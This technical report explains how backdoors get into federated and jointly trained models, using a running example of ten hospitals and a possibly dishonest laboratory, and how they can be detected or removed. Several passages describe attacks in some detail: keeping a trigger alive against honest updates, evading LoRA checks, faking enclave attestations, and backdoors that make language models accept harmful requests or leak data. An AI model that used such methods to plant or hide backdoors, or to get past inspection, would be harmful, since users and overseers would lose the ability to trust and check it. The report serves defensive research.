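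Some federations let each participant keep part of the model private. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this against a dishonest participant in 600 experiments. When participants shared the feature extractor but kept their classifiers private, attack success could fall below 10%. Sharing the whole model gave no such benefit. The private classifiers stopped the backdoor from spreading between participants, but a trigger in the laboratory's extractor does not depend on this spread, because all ten hospitals receive it on the first day.

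### Training adapters on a compromised base model

If the hospitals adopt a language model to draft reports, they will probably train adapters, which leave the laboratory's base model unchanged. The trigger's weight of 10 would still be 10 after any number of rounds. An adapter could cancel it only by learning a correction of about −10, and training on clean reports would do little to produce one. For this reason, adapters usually left the backdoor active when a single party fine-tuned a backdoored model.

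The updates are also far smaller than the base. In one model Chen and colleagues used, the adapter had 16.8 million weights and the base had over 6.7 billion. Even a server that examined every adapter update perfectly would check only about one weight for every 400 in the base.

A direct test would start from a language model with a known backdoor, have several honest parties train a shared adapter on clean data, and measure attack success after each round. No published study seems to have done this. Chen and colleagues trained adapters with ten participants for 20 rounds, but the attackers were among the participants. Zhao and colleagues came closer, with ten honest participants training adapters for 100 rounds. Attack success was 93% to nearly 100% with 10% of the training data poisoned, but the backdoor came from the participants' data, and the base models were ordinary public ones.

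Without that experiment, the hospitals have only the single-party results as evidence. Averaging adapters from ten hospitals might produce a stronger or more varied correction than one hospital could, but it might also cancel useful differences between the adapters. Until somebody tests this, it would be reasonable to assume that the backdoor survives.

### An inherited trigger and a dishonest participant

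The laboratory might also have an ally among the hospitals, or a dishonest hospital might discover the trigger later. Suppose the trigger's weight is again 10, and honest training at ten equally large hospitals would shrink it by 2% a round. Nine honest hospitals each send −0.2. The tenth can keep the weight at 10 by sending +1.8, because the ten changes then add up to zero. To raise the weight from 0 to 10 in one round, the tenth would have to send +100 if the others left it unchanged.

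Maintaining an inherited backdoor may therefore require much less conspicuous updates than planting a new one. Zhao and colleagues describe a related effect in ordinary training. Once a model has learned a backdoor, poisoned examples no longer produce much error, so updates from participants with poisoned data start to resemble clean ones. A dishonest hospital that joined a federation whose starting model already contained the trigger would begin at this stage, and would only have to restore what the other participants' updates had erased.

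Robust aggregation could still help here. The median of nine changes of −0.2 and one of +1.8 is −0.2, so the backdoor would keep fading. This is a good reason to use robust aggregation, even though it cannot remove a backdoor that came with the starting weights. The server would need to avoid discarding unusual updates from honest participants, such as the children's hospital.

None of these experiments combines a backdoored starting model with a dishonest participant who maintains the backdoor, so the hospitals would need to run their own. They can reuse their copies with planted triggers to rehearse the whole of joint training, with the aggregation rule and amount of local training they intend to use. One run should have only honest participants, and another should include a participant who tries to preserve the trigger. If they plan to use distillation, they should also run the rehearsal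 with and without it.

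## What changes when the parties cannot inspect each other's models

So far, the hospitals have held all the weights of the laboratory's model, and their server has received each hospital's update separately. Many projects allow less access. The hospitals may have to hide their updates from the server, because an update can reveal details of the patient data behind it. The laboratory may also refuse to share its weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, explains why suppliers refuse: the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a growing number of organisations treat the security of weights as a matter of national security.

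### What each party can still check

| What a party can see | Checks that remain | Checks lost |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including each party's update | Every scan of the starting model and the global model; filtering updates; tracing an odd update to its sender | None |
| The global model, but no single update | Every scan of the starting model and the global model; voting on each new global model | Filtering and tracing updates |
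| Only its own part of a split model | Hashes and weight analysis of that part; tests of the whole model on chosen inputs | Scans of the other parts; trigger inversion, unless the other parties send back gradients |
| Only a query interface | Tests on chosen inputs; detection from the answers, and from output probabilities if the supplier provides them | Hashes, weight analysis, and every scan that uses gradients or activations |

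In a split model, each party holds some of the layers and passes their outputs to the party with the next layers. For example, each hospital might run the first half of the X-ray network and the laboratory the second half. Encryption can also hide a model, so that a hospital computes with weights it cannot read. A hospital scanning an encrypted model for triggers can do no more than it could through a query interface.

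### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic technique as adding masks that sum to zero. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for some weight. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 5 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

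| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | +2 − 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds the messages to get 12, then divides by three to get an average update of 4, the same result it would have got from the real updates. In practice the masks are random numbers from a huge range, so a single message reveals nothing about the update inside it.

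The server can no longer filter updates. If a dishonest hospital C chose an update of 100, its masked message would be 99 and the total would be 111. The server might notice the large total, but it could not trace it to hospital C, because an honest update with a large mask could produce the same message. Taking the median doesn't help either, because the median of the masked messages, 5, is not an estimate of the median of the real updates, which is 4.

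This rules out most forms of robust aggregation, including recent ones. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents a defence that combines seven kinds of evidence and needs no clean data on the server, but the server has to see each participant's update. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai have the server plant a harmless task in the global model before each round. They found that a new backdoor helps preserve an older one that leads to the same answer. A participant's model that still performs the server's task unusually well is therefore suspicious, but the server has to test each model separately.

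The same effect could be a problem for the hospitals, because if the server's own task led to the answer "routine", it might also help preserve the laboratory's trigger. The hospitals should therefore include any such defence in their rehearsal with planted triggers.

Filtering can also fail even when the server can read every update. Li and Dai tested an existing filter, FLAME, on a federation of 100 participants with dissimilar data, one of whom was malicious. FLAME caught anywhere from none to all of the malicious updates, depending on how aggressively the attacker trained, and discarded 34% to 44% of the honest ones. Li and Dai were comparing FLAME with their own method, but the result suggests that the filtering prevented by secure aggregation is often fairly weak protection.

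### Why an inherited trigger is still visible

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update but not the combined result. In ordinary federated learning, every hospital receives the global model in readable form because it has to train that model in the next round. Each hospital can therefore run trigger inversion or weight analysis on the starting model and any later version, and compare model hashes with the other hospitals.

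Hiding the hospitals' updates makes a trigger that came with the laboratory's weights almost no harder to find, because the trigger was never in any update. But the hospitals can no longer catch a dishonest hospital that preserves the trigger. In the earlier example, nine hospitals each sent −0.2 for the trigger's weight and the tenth cancelled this with +1.8. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of zero, as it would if none of the hospitals' images affected that weight.

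Splitting the model between parties makes inspection even harder, because a harmful rule may exist only when the parts are combined. Suppose the first half of the X-ray network outputs 1 when the laboratory's mark is present, and the second half subtracts 6 from the urgency score when it receives that 1. A hospital that inspects the first half finds a neuron that responds to small marks, which is common in image networks. The party with the second half finds a large negative weight, which may also be normal.

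*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can evade checks in federated training of LoRA adapters. A LoRA update consists of two small matrices whose product is the change to the model, and many systems check each matrix separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and honest participants send either 3 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 3, so the product is always 0.3. An attacker who sends 3 and 3 stays within the normal range for both numbers, but the product is 9.

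In experiments, such updates passed standard checks and made language models produce more factual and grammatical errors. On a model with 13 billion weights, a score for overlap with reference texts fell from 0.83 to 0.71. The attack biased or degraded the model's answers generally, without a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors in split models. The remedy for LoRA is simple because the server holds both matrices and could multiply them before checking. The parties to a split model can't do the equivalent without showing each other their parts.

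### Participants test the global model and vote

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, designed a check that works with secure aggregation because it examines only the global model:

1. After a round, the server sends the new global model to a group of participants, together with a history of recently accepted models.
2. Each participant runs all of these models on its own data and calculates how the errors in each class changed from one model to the next.
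3. The participant votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unlike the earlier ones.
4. If enough participants vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

For a class *y*, the change between an old model *f* and a new one *f′* on a participant's data *D* is:

$$
v_y = \text{err}_{D,y}(f) - \text{err}_{D,y}(f')
$$

Suppose a hospital finds that five successive models misclassified 6.0%, 5.9%, 5.9%, 5.7% and 5.6% of its urgent X-rays, and that the newest one misclassifies 8.1%. The earlier changes were at most 0.2 percentage points, so the 2.5-point rise stands out. Andreina and colleagues also count the inputs that the model wrongly places in each class, and use a standard outlier measure to decide how unusual the combined changes are.

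The number of votes needed to reject a model has to allow for dishonest voters. With *n* voters, of whom up to *m* may be dishonest, the number *q* should satisfy:

$$
m < q \le n - m
$$

If three of ten hospitals might be dishonest, *q*, the number of votes needed to reject a model, should be between 4 and 7. The three then cannot block honest models by themselves, and the seven honest hospitals can reject a bad model without the others' votes. Honest voters can also be wrong because their data are limited. In the experiments, with ten voters per round, a threshold of five to seven votes worked well.

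With a history of about 20 models and five votes needed, participants caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and rejected only 2% to 4% of honest rounds. A server running the same check alone on its own small dataset rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. On a handwriting dataset, the check missed every attack with a history of 10 models but caught them all with 20. When the attacker knew about the check and tried to avoid it, participants and server voting together still caught every attack on CIFAR-10.

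This test uses earlier global models as its standard of normal behaviour. If the laboratory's backdoor is in the starting weights, every model in the history contains it, so there is no sudden change to detect. Andreina and colleagues argue that backdoors planted early soon disappear because an immature model changes a lot from round to round. That may not hold for the laboratory's model, which is already good at its task.

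But the voting procedure can use other tests. Each hospital could look for an inherited trigger directly by running trigger inversion on the global model with its own X-rays, then vote on the result. Andreina and colleagues evaluated only the comparison of errors. Ten such votes would also be weaker evidence than they appear, because the TrojAI results showed that detectors often make the same mistakes.

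*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) points out that an attacker can defeat a vote based on errors by making the malicious model perform well on ordinary validation data. It proposes comparing the models' internal representations of inputs instead.

### An agreed auditor holds the weights

A laboratory that refuses to give its weights to ten hospitals may agree to give them to one auditor under contract. The auditor can then run every scan that needs the weights and report only the results. The hospitals have to rely on the auditor to be skilled and independent, and the laboratory has to rely on the auditor to keep the weights secure.

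Passing the audit clears only the copy the auditor received. If the laboratory later lets the hospitals send X-rays through an interface, the hospitals cannot tell whether it runs the model the auditor scanned. The auditor also has to scan the model again after joint training, because training can activate a dormant backdoor. A consortium that trains for months therefore needs a continuing arrangement with the auditor.

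Common rules for such access are still in development. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on discussions with 39 experts in all. NIST is working with OpenMined, which builds software for private computation, on evaluations that protect both a developer's model and a data owner's data. NIST plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

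### Scanning inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the owner of the machine should not be able to read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. A scan of the laboratory's model could proceed as follows:

1. The laboratory and the hospitals agree on a scanning program and record its hash.
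2. The enclave starts the program, and the processor signs an attestation containing that hash.
3. The laboratory checks the attestation and sends its weights in encrypted form, which only this enclave can decrypt. The hospitals send their test X-rays in the same way.
4. The program runs the scan and releases only the agreed result.
5. The processor signs a second statement, which connects the result to the hashes of the weights, the program and the test data.

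If the laboratory later runs the model for the hospitals in another enclave, the hospitals can check that its hash matches the one in the scan result. This confirms that the model being run is the one that was scanned, which an ordinary auditor's report does not.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that follows a very similar procedure. It ran three standard benchmarks, but no backdoor scans, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Using general-purpose processors raised the cost by a factor of about 22, and the enclave raised it by a further factor of about 2. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with enclaves to reduce the overall overhead to as little as five times.

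Even the higher cost would be affordable for an occasional scan. If each of the 510 texts that Microsoft's scanner generates had 100 tokens, generating them in the prototype would cost about $3 and take nearly eight hours, compared with about four minutes on the graphics processor. The rest of the scan would add to the cost and time because it tests many candidate triggers.

The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights to 4 bits each. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4%, while a less compressed version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. Their system can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but a backdoor might behave differently in the two. The hospitals should ask for a scan of the version they will use.

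Similar systems already work with commercial models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that hid the weights of its Gemini model from outside evaluators and the evaluators' test prompts from Google. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier, smaller pilot, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open model in place of Anthropic's models.

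These pilots tested how models respond to prompts. They show that two parties can evaluate a model without revealing their secrets to each other, but none of them demonstrated trigger inversion or weight analysis inside an enclave. A scanner would also need careful limits on its output. Microsoft's scanner makes a model reproduce its training text, which the laboratory might not want anyone to read, so the enclave might have to release only a yes-or-no result.

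The parties also have to trust the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory, an attack called TEE.fail. With some of these keys, an attacker can run AI programs outside Nvidia's protected environment and still produce valid attestations. A laboratory that hosted the machine could use such an attack to fake a clean scan.

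TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so neither the laboratory nor a hospital should host the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, which makes a false result harder to produce. However, the weights could also leak from each additional system.

### Proving that a scan took place

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, the laboratory could prove that a scan found nothing in its model without showing the weights. The scan has to apply to a fixed model, so the laboratory first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), the commitment must reveal nothing about the weights, and the laboratory must be unable to open it later with different ones.

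The hospitals should choose any random elements of the scan, such as the test X-rays, after the laboratory commits to its model. Otherwise the laboratory could privately scan many versions and commit to one that passes. Once the hospitals have chosen, the laboratory runs the scan and produces a proof, which the hospitals check against the commitment.

*Certified but Private* presents a working system for such proofs, but what it proves is that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to an input. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) comes closer to a backdoor scan. It proposes that each participant prove that its hidden model has passed a stated backdoor check. The chance that a false proof is accepted is:

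$$
\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{\lambda}
$$

Here λ is a security setting. With λ = 40, the chance is about one in 11 million.

The check is much weaker than the proof that the model passed it. It removes the neuron that is least active on a validation set and flags the model if accuracy then drops by more than a set amount. A neuron that responds only to the laboratory's mark would be inactive on clean X-rays, so removing it might not change the accuracy. The model could then pass with its trigger undetected, and the hospitals would still have an almost unbreakable proof that it passed.

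Stronger scans would take a lot of computation to prove. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of ordinary model outputs as orders of magnitude slower than their hardware approach, and trigger inversion requires computing thousands of such outputs and their gradients. Proving a serious backdoor scan on a large model has so far only been proposed.

There is also a limit that applies to every form of inspection. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain technical constraints, clean and backdoored models can have almost the same probability distribution over all their weights. If the distance between the two distributions is ε, every possible test satisfies:

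$$
\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}] \le \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}] + \varepsilon
$$

With ε = 0.02, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 5% could detect at most 7% of these backdoors. This limit holds even with unlimited computing power, whereas the earlier results by Goldwasser and colleagues concerned tests that run in a reasonable time. The secret in this construction is an input that the model treats almost like a blank one, so the theorem does not directly cover the laboratory's visible mark.

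### Detection through queries alone

Through a query interface, the hospitals can see only a model's inputs and answers. For a language model, they could try the method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), which starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then uses each answer as the next prompt. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

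The method was tested on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts per model and up to ten steps per prompt. It found a backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19%), while repeating the same prompt succeeded only once. It also raised two false alarms, so 23 of its 25 detections (92%) were correct. Stopping after four steps still found the backdoors in all five models, removed the false alarms and reduced the number of queries per model from 200 to 80.

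A clean result from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than it would be if every prompt had an independent 19% chance of exposing a backdoor. In that case, 20 prompts would expose nearly 99% of backdoored models. But the chance clearly varies between models, since no prompt exposed the backdoor in one of the six models.

The backdoors in this test also produced obviously malicious strings. If the hospitals' report-writing model left out a finding, the hospitals could read the answer and see nothing wrong. The method doesn't work for the X-ray classifier, because its output is a label and not another X-ray. With query access to the classifier, the hospitals could add many different marks to urgent X-rays and look for changed answers, but without gradients they would be searching largely by trial and error.

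The detectors BAIT and ICLScan also work without access to the weights, but some suppliers provide only part of the output probabilities that BAIT needs. Hasan and Hossain cite near-perfect results for ICLScan with 10 to 20 queries, but it did much worse in Microsoft's comparison.

Other methods examine each request while the model is in use. *ConfGuard* (2025) needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, and *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tries to detect inputs containing triggers when the supplier provides only an interface. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which Hasan and Hossain also describe, prompts the model to explain its reasoning and checks whether the explanation agrees with the answer. This method detected more than 80% of triggered inputs in most tests, but smaller models may reason too poorly for it to work.

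A supplier can also change the model behind the interface at any time, or use a clean version to answer queries it suspects are tests. The hospitals cannot rule this out with any number of queries.

| Substitute for open inspection | Whom the hospitals must trust | What a pass shows | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants vote | Most of the voters, and the server that sends out the model and counts the votes | The latest round did not noticeably change the errors on the voters' data | Simulations |
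| Auditor holds the weights | The auditor | The auditor's scans found nothing in the copy it received | Possible by contract; common rules in development |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer, and anyone with physical access to the machine | The agreed program gave this result for the weights with this hash | Pilots with test prompts, not backdoor scans |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof system and its software | The stated scan found nothing in the committed model | Working for some robustness checks; a proposal for backdoor scans |
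| Queries alone | The supplier, to keep providing the same model | The tests produced no misbehaviour that the hospitals recognised | Experiments on small sets of language models |

### How hidden models shift risk to the supplier and the server

When the hospitals cannot inspect a model, they depend more on whoever can change it. A closed interface protects a supplier's trade secrets, but *Probe before You Talk* notes that an attacker may choose one to avoid scans. Secure aggregation similarly limits what the server can learn about each hospital, but the server still distributes the global model and could alter it first. Two studies from June 2026 show what a dishonest server could do.

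In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the server never sees the participants' data, but it uses their updates to reconstruct text resembling their training examples. It then uses that text to add a backdoor to the final model, so that the model recommends a particular clinic, for example, when a question contains the trigger. The reconstructed text is important for hiding the attack, because backdoors built with generic medical text noticeably lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

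Secure aggregation did not prevent the attack, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time even when the server saw only the sum of the updates. The federations had four or six participants, so each one contributed a large part of the total. With as much noise added to the updates as stable training allowed, the backdoor still worked at least 95% of the time, even though the average rating of the model's answers fell from 7.7 to 3.7 out of 10.

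The participants have better options if they receive the global model in readable form. Zhu and colleagues found that the server's final change was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the usual change between rounds, so a participant who kept earlier versions could notice it. An attacker could avoid detection by making a smaller change. Training the model for 100 more steps at a participant's own site also reduced attack success from 95% to 8%, though the attacker had not designed this backdoor to survive further training.

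A more direct remedy is to verify the server's arithmetic. In the example with three hospitals, the total was 12 and the average 4. If the weight was 100 before the round, it has to be 104 afterwards, and any hospital that knew the correct total would catch a server that returned 109. Some secure aggregation protocols let participants confirm that total even if the server is dishonest. Zhu and colleagues mention one, ELSA, but say that such protocols still require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of weights.

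The other study, by Shi and colleagues, describes an altered adapter that makes a participant's update record that participant's training examples, which the server can later read. They call this a "privacy backdoor", although it needs no trigger. In most of their main tests, which had ten participants, the attack recovered 59% to 79% of one participant's examples despite secure aggregation. Some recovered texts were almost exact copies, but with the usual training method for language models they were often only approximate.

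The altered adapter changed the model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so an accuracy test would not expose it. Inspecting the weights might expose it, because the adapter contains repeated rows and unusual starting values. An attacker could try to disguise these signs, but according to Shi and colleagues this would make the attack less effective. In their experiments the dishonest party was the server, but the adapter's supplier could also prepare it in advance and work with someone at the server.

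To find out which examples belong to a particular hospital, the server has to send that hospital a different adapter from the one it sends the others. The hospitals can detect this by comparing hashes of their adapters directly, without going through the server. If all ten receive the same altered adapter, their hashes will match. The server can still recover examples in that case, but it cannot easily tell which hospital they came from.

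### Whether hiding the updates is worth it

Secure aggregation offers less privacy with ten hospitals than it would with millions of phones. Each hospital contributes about a tenth of the total, and both June studies recovered information from totals alone. Secure aggregation still prevents the server from reading each hospital's update, which matters if an outside company runs the server. The main drawback is that a dishonest hospital becomes harder to catch.

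The hospitals can recover some of that protection by using a protocol in which each participant proves that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. Suppose the limit for the trigger's weight is 0.5. The dishonest hospital can then send at most +0.5 against the other nine hospitals' combined −1.8. The average change is −0.13, compared with −0.20 without an attacker, so the trigger still fades, but more slowly.

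The hospitals could also form groups and let the server see one total for each group. The server could then compare the groups and reject a suspicious one, but each hospital would be hidden among only two or three others. The server would also lose the contributions of the honest hospitals in any group it rejected.

Secure aggregation is a reasonable choice for the hospitals if they distrust the server more than each other. They should require that every hospital receive the starting model and each global model in readable form, and they should keep copies and compare hashes among themselves. Accepting a closed or split model from the laboratory would be a much greater concession, because it hides the weights that may contain the trigger. Before agreeing, the hospitals should at least insist on a scan by an independent auditor or in attested hardware, and on a way to confirm that the model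 they use is the one that passed.

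## Removing a suspected trigger and limiting harm after release

If a scan or an auditor flags the laboratory's model, the hospitals can reject it, repair it, or use it under limits that make a wrong answer less dangerous. Many flags are false alarms, so the hospitals should first test the suspicious pattern on new X-rays.

Only rejecting the model is certain to keep its trigger out of the project. But the hospitals would lose the accuracy that attracted them to the laboratory, and a replacement could also have a backdoor. Repair makes more sense if they hold all the weights, have enough clean X-rays and cannot find a comparable model. It also suits natural trojans better than planted triggers, which an attacker may have designed to survive repair. If the laboratory offers only a query interface, the hospitals cannot change the weights, so they must either reject the model or limit the harm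 a trigger could do.

### How to score a repair

A repair can leave the trigger working, and it can also damage the model. The TrojAI programme combined both in a score that Reese and colleagues call fidelity:

$$
F = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
$$

*A* is the attack success rate and *C* is clean accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate of the laboratory's model from 95% to 19% and its clean accuracy from 95% to 85.5%. The two factors are 0.8 and 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.72.

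A repair that removed the trigger completely but lowered accuracy to 68.4% would also score 0.72. The hospitals could not use that model, because guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy. They should set separate limits for trigger removal and accuracy.

### Removing neurons that clean data does not use

Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, in the hope that they serve only the trigger. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

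Fine-pruning works badly when the trigger and the normal task use the same neurons. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) tried it on jointly trained models that dishonest participants had backdoored. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average attack success from 98% to 9% and accuracy from 82% to 73%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 42%.

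A consortium that prunes its model after a false alarm could also ruin a classifier that had no backdoor. In a TrojAI round on traffic signs, simple weight pruning left attack success at 24%. Accuracy on clean inputs was then 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for those without a backdoor. Pruning was also only a partial remedy in the experiments with a poisoned generator.

### Forgetting and relearning

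Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because it barely changes some of the weights. Super-fine-tuning varies the learning rate on a schedule that includes a phase of very large steps. These steps can push the model away from weights that support both the normal task and the backdoor, and further training on clean data then restores performance on the normal task.

SEAM, short for selective amnesia, makes the model forget on purpose. According to Reese and colleagues, it has two stages:

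1. The defender trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, until it can perform neither its normal task nor the backdoor.
2. The defender retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled clean inputs, which restores the normal task.

The relearning data contain no triggers, so the model does not relearn the backdoor from them. Reese and colleagues call SEAM and ETF-FT promising and say that both improved fidelity over earlier defences on image and text tasks. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with fixed, evenly spaced random weights and then fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean dataset.

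Training on random labels does not weaken every trigger. In the linear X-ray model, the gradient for the trigger's weight is zero on clean images, whatever their labels. SEAM can therefore weaken a trigger only through weights that clean images also use. Pruning works best when the trigger has its own neurons. The hospitals do not know which case they have, so they have good reason to try both methods on copies of the model.

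### Distillation and merging with a clean model

Distillation into a new model usually removes an ordinary backdoor, but it doesn't remove every kind. The hospitals would need enough X-rays to train the new model well. A variant called attention distillation keeps the suspect model and trains it to focus on the same parts of an input as a cleaner teacher model. Reese and colleagues describe a version that needed only 5% of the clean training data.

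Merging blends the suspect weights with those of a clean model. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, start from a trusted pretrained model and train it with LoRA on less than a tenth of the original training data. They then combine the two models. The simplest way to do this is:

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}
$$

The setting *t* controls how much of the clean model goes into the mixture. If the trigger's weight is 10 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean one, *t* = 0.5 leaves 5. That could still outweigh the signs of disease, which contributed 3 in the earlier example. Merging can weaken the trigger more in a deep network. If the trigger's signal passes through three layers and merging halves it in each, an eighth remains. By default, Chen and colleagues merge along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight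 line.

They compared several repairs on the same backdoored models. These are the results for Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, when it classified film reviews:

| Repair | Several trigger words needed: attack success / clean accuracy | Backdoor added by editing weights: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 91% | 100% / 72% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% / 94% | 5% / 89% |
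| Fine-pruning | 33% / 87% | 32% / 70% |
| Attention distillation | 13% / 86% | 44% / 70% |
| Lethe | 7% / 94% | 2% / 82% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on one backdoor and nearly removed the other, and it gave higher accuracy than Lethe. Lethe was more consistent. In its main classification comparison, which covered three models, five attacks and two tasks, attack success was at most 7% in all 30 combinations, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. Lethe's developers ran these tests themselves, and all the models were language models.

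Merging also needs a clean model related to the suspect one. In the setting that Chen and colleagues studied, the customer supplies the pretrained model and pays someone else to fine-tune it, so a clean original exists. The hospitals could use the public network that the laboratory started from, if it has the same architecture as the suspect model. If the backdoor was already in that network, merging would add it back.

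### Suppressing a few critical neurons

A more selective form of pruning first looks for the trigger and then for the neurons that respond to it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, designed such a method for backdoors that make a language model accept harmful requests. It searches for a short string that makes the model process a harmful request as if it were an ordinary one. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, *a*<sub>trig</sub>, and without it, *a*<sub>norm</sub>. When both are positive, the neuron counts as critical if:

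$$
a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{norm}} > \eta
\quad\text{and}\quad
\frac{a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{norm}}}{a_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda
$$

Suppose the thresholds η and λ are 0.5 and 2. A neuron whose activation goes from 0.2 to 1.4 is critical, because the rise of 1.2 is six times the original value, but one that goes from 5.0 to 5.8 is not, because the rise is only 16%. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the weights of the critical neurons by a factor below 1, which can be 0.

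The search needed 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Across six open models, Li and colleagues report that changing 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of normal performance on average. A 95% relative reduction would lower a 70% attack success rate to 3.5%.

This precision depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the backdoor made a report-writing model omit a finding, a search based on harmful requests would probably miss it.

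### Repairing a jointly trained model

A repair that works on centrally trained models can work poorly on federated ones. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied super-fine-tuning to federated image classifiers, and it performed poorly. Its large steps often made the gradients grow out of control and destroyed the weights. They suggest that either the method is very sensitive to its settings or federated training produces models that respond differently.

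To fix this, they limit the length of each gradient. If the gradient is (30, 40), its length is 50. With a limit of 5, the repair uses (3, 4), which has the same direction but a tenth of the length. They gave the server 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training data. This was fewer than an average participant held, and adding more images helped very little.

With this change, the repair removed an ordinary backdoor that one of 20 participants had planted. It did much worse when the attacker had embedded the backdoor more strongly. Attack success was still 87% after the repair, compared with nearly 100% without a defence, and accuracy was 79% instead of 83%.

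Fenaux and colleagues argue that filters and repairs fail in complementary ways. Filters catch updates that differ greatly from honest ones, and a repair can remove a backdoor that small updates have planted. They therefore combined the two and tested them against eight malicious participants out of 20, who knew the defence and every honest update:

| Filter used with the repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
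|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 36% | 80% |

Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated because they count an attack as successful only if it works on more than 50% of inputs. A trigger that works on 36% of inputs would still be dangerous in a hospital.

The 87% figure is probably a better guide to the laboratory's trigger than the 14% figure, because filtering updates does not change the starting weights. The laboratory could also embed the trigger as strongly as it liked before delivery.

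SCRUB-FL repairs the model after joint training without pooling the participants' data. Participants prepare for the repair while they train:

1. Each participant looks for suspicious examples in its own data. It flags examples whose internal features differ from the rest of their class, and also splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one.
2. It trains a small image generator on the flagged examples and sends the generator's weights to the server along with its usual update.
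3. The server averages the generators. After joint training has finished, it uses the result to produce 1,000 images that should resemble inputs with the trigger.
4. The server retrains the model with these images and 500 clean ones.

The retraining minimises a loss with two parts:

$$
L = 3\,L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{preserve}}
$$

*L*<sub>forget</sub> is low when the model assigns equal probability to every class for a generated image, and *L*<sub>preserve</sub> is low when it classifies the clean images correctly. The method removes no neurons, so those used for both the trigger and the normal task can still contribute to the normal task.

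Wehbi and colleagues tested SCRUB-FL with 100 participants, of whom 20% to 40% were malicious. Average attack success fell from 98% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99% to 4% on traffic signs. Accuracy fell by about four points on CIFAR-10 and five on traffic signs. Two defences that operate during training, FLAME and FLTrust, left attack success between 47% and 68%. The 500 clean images came from the test set, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too favourable.

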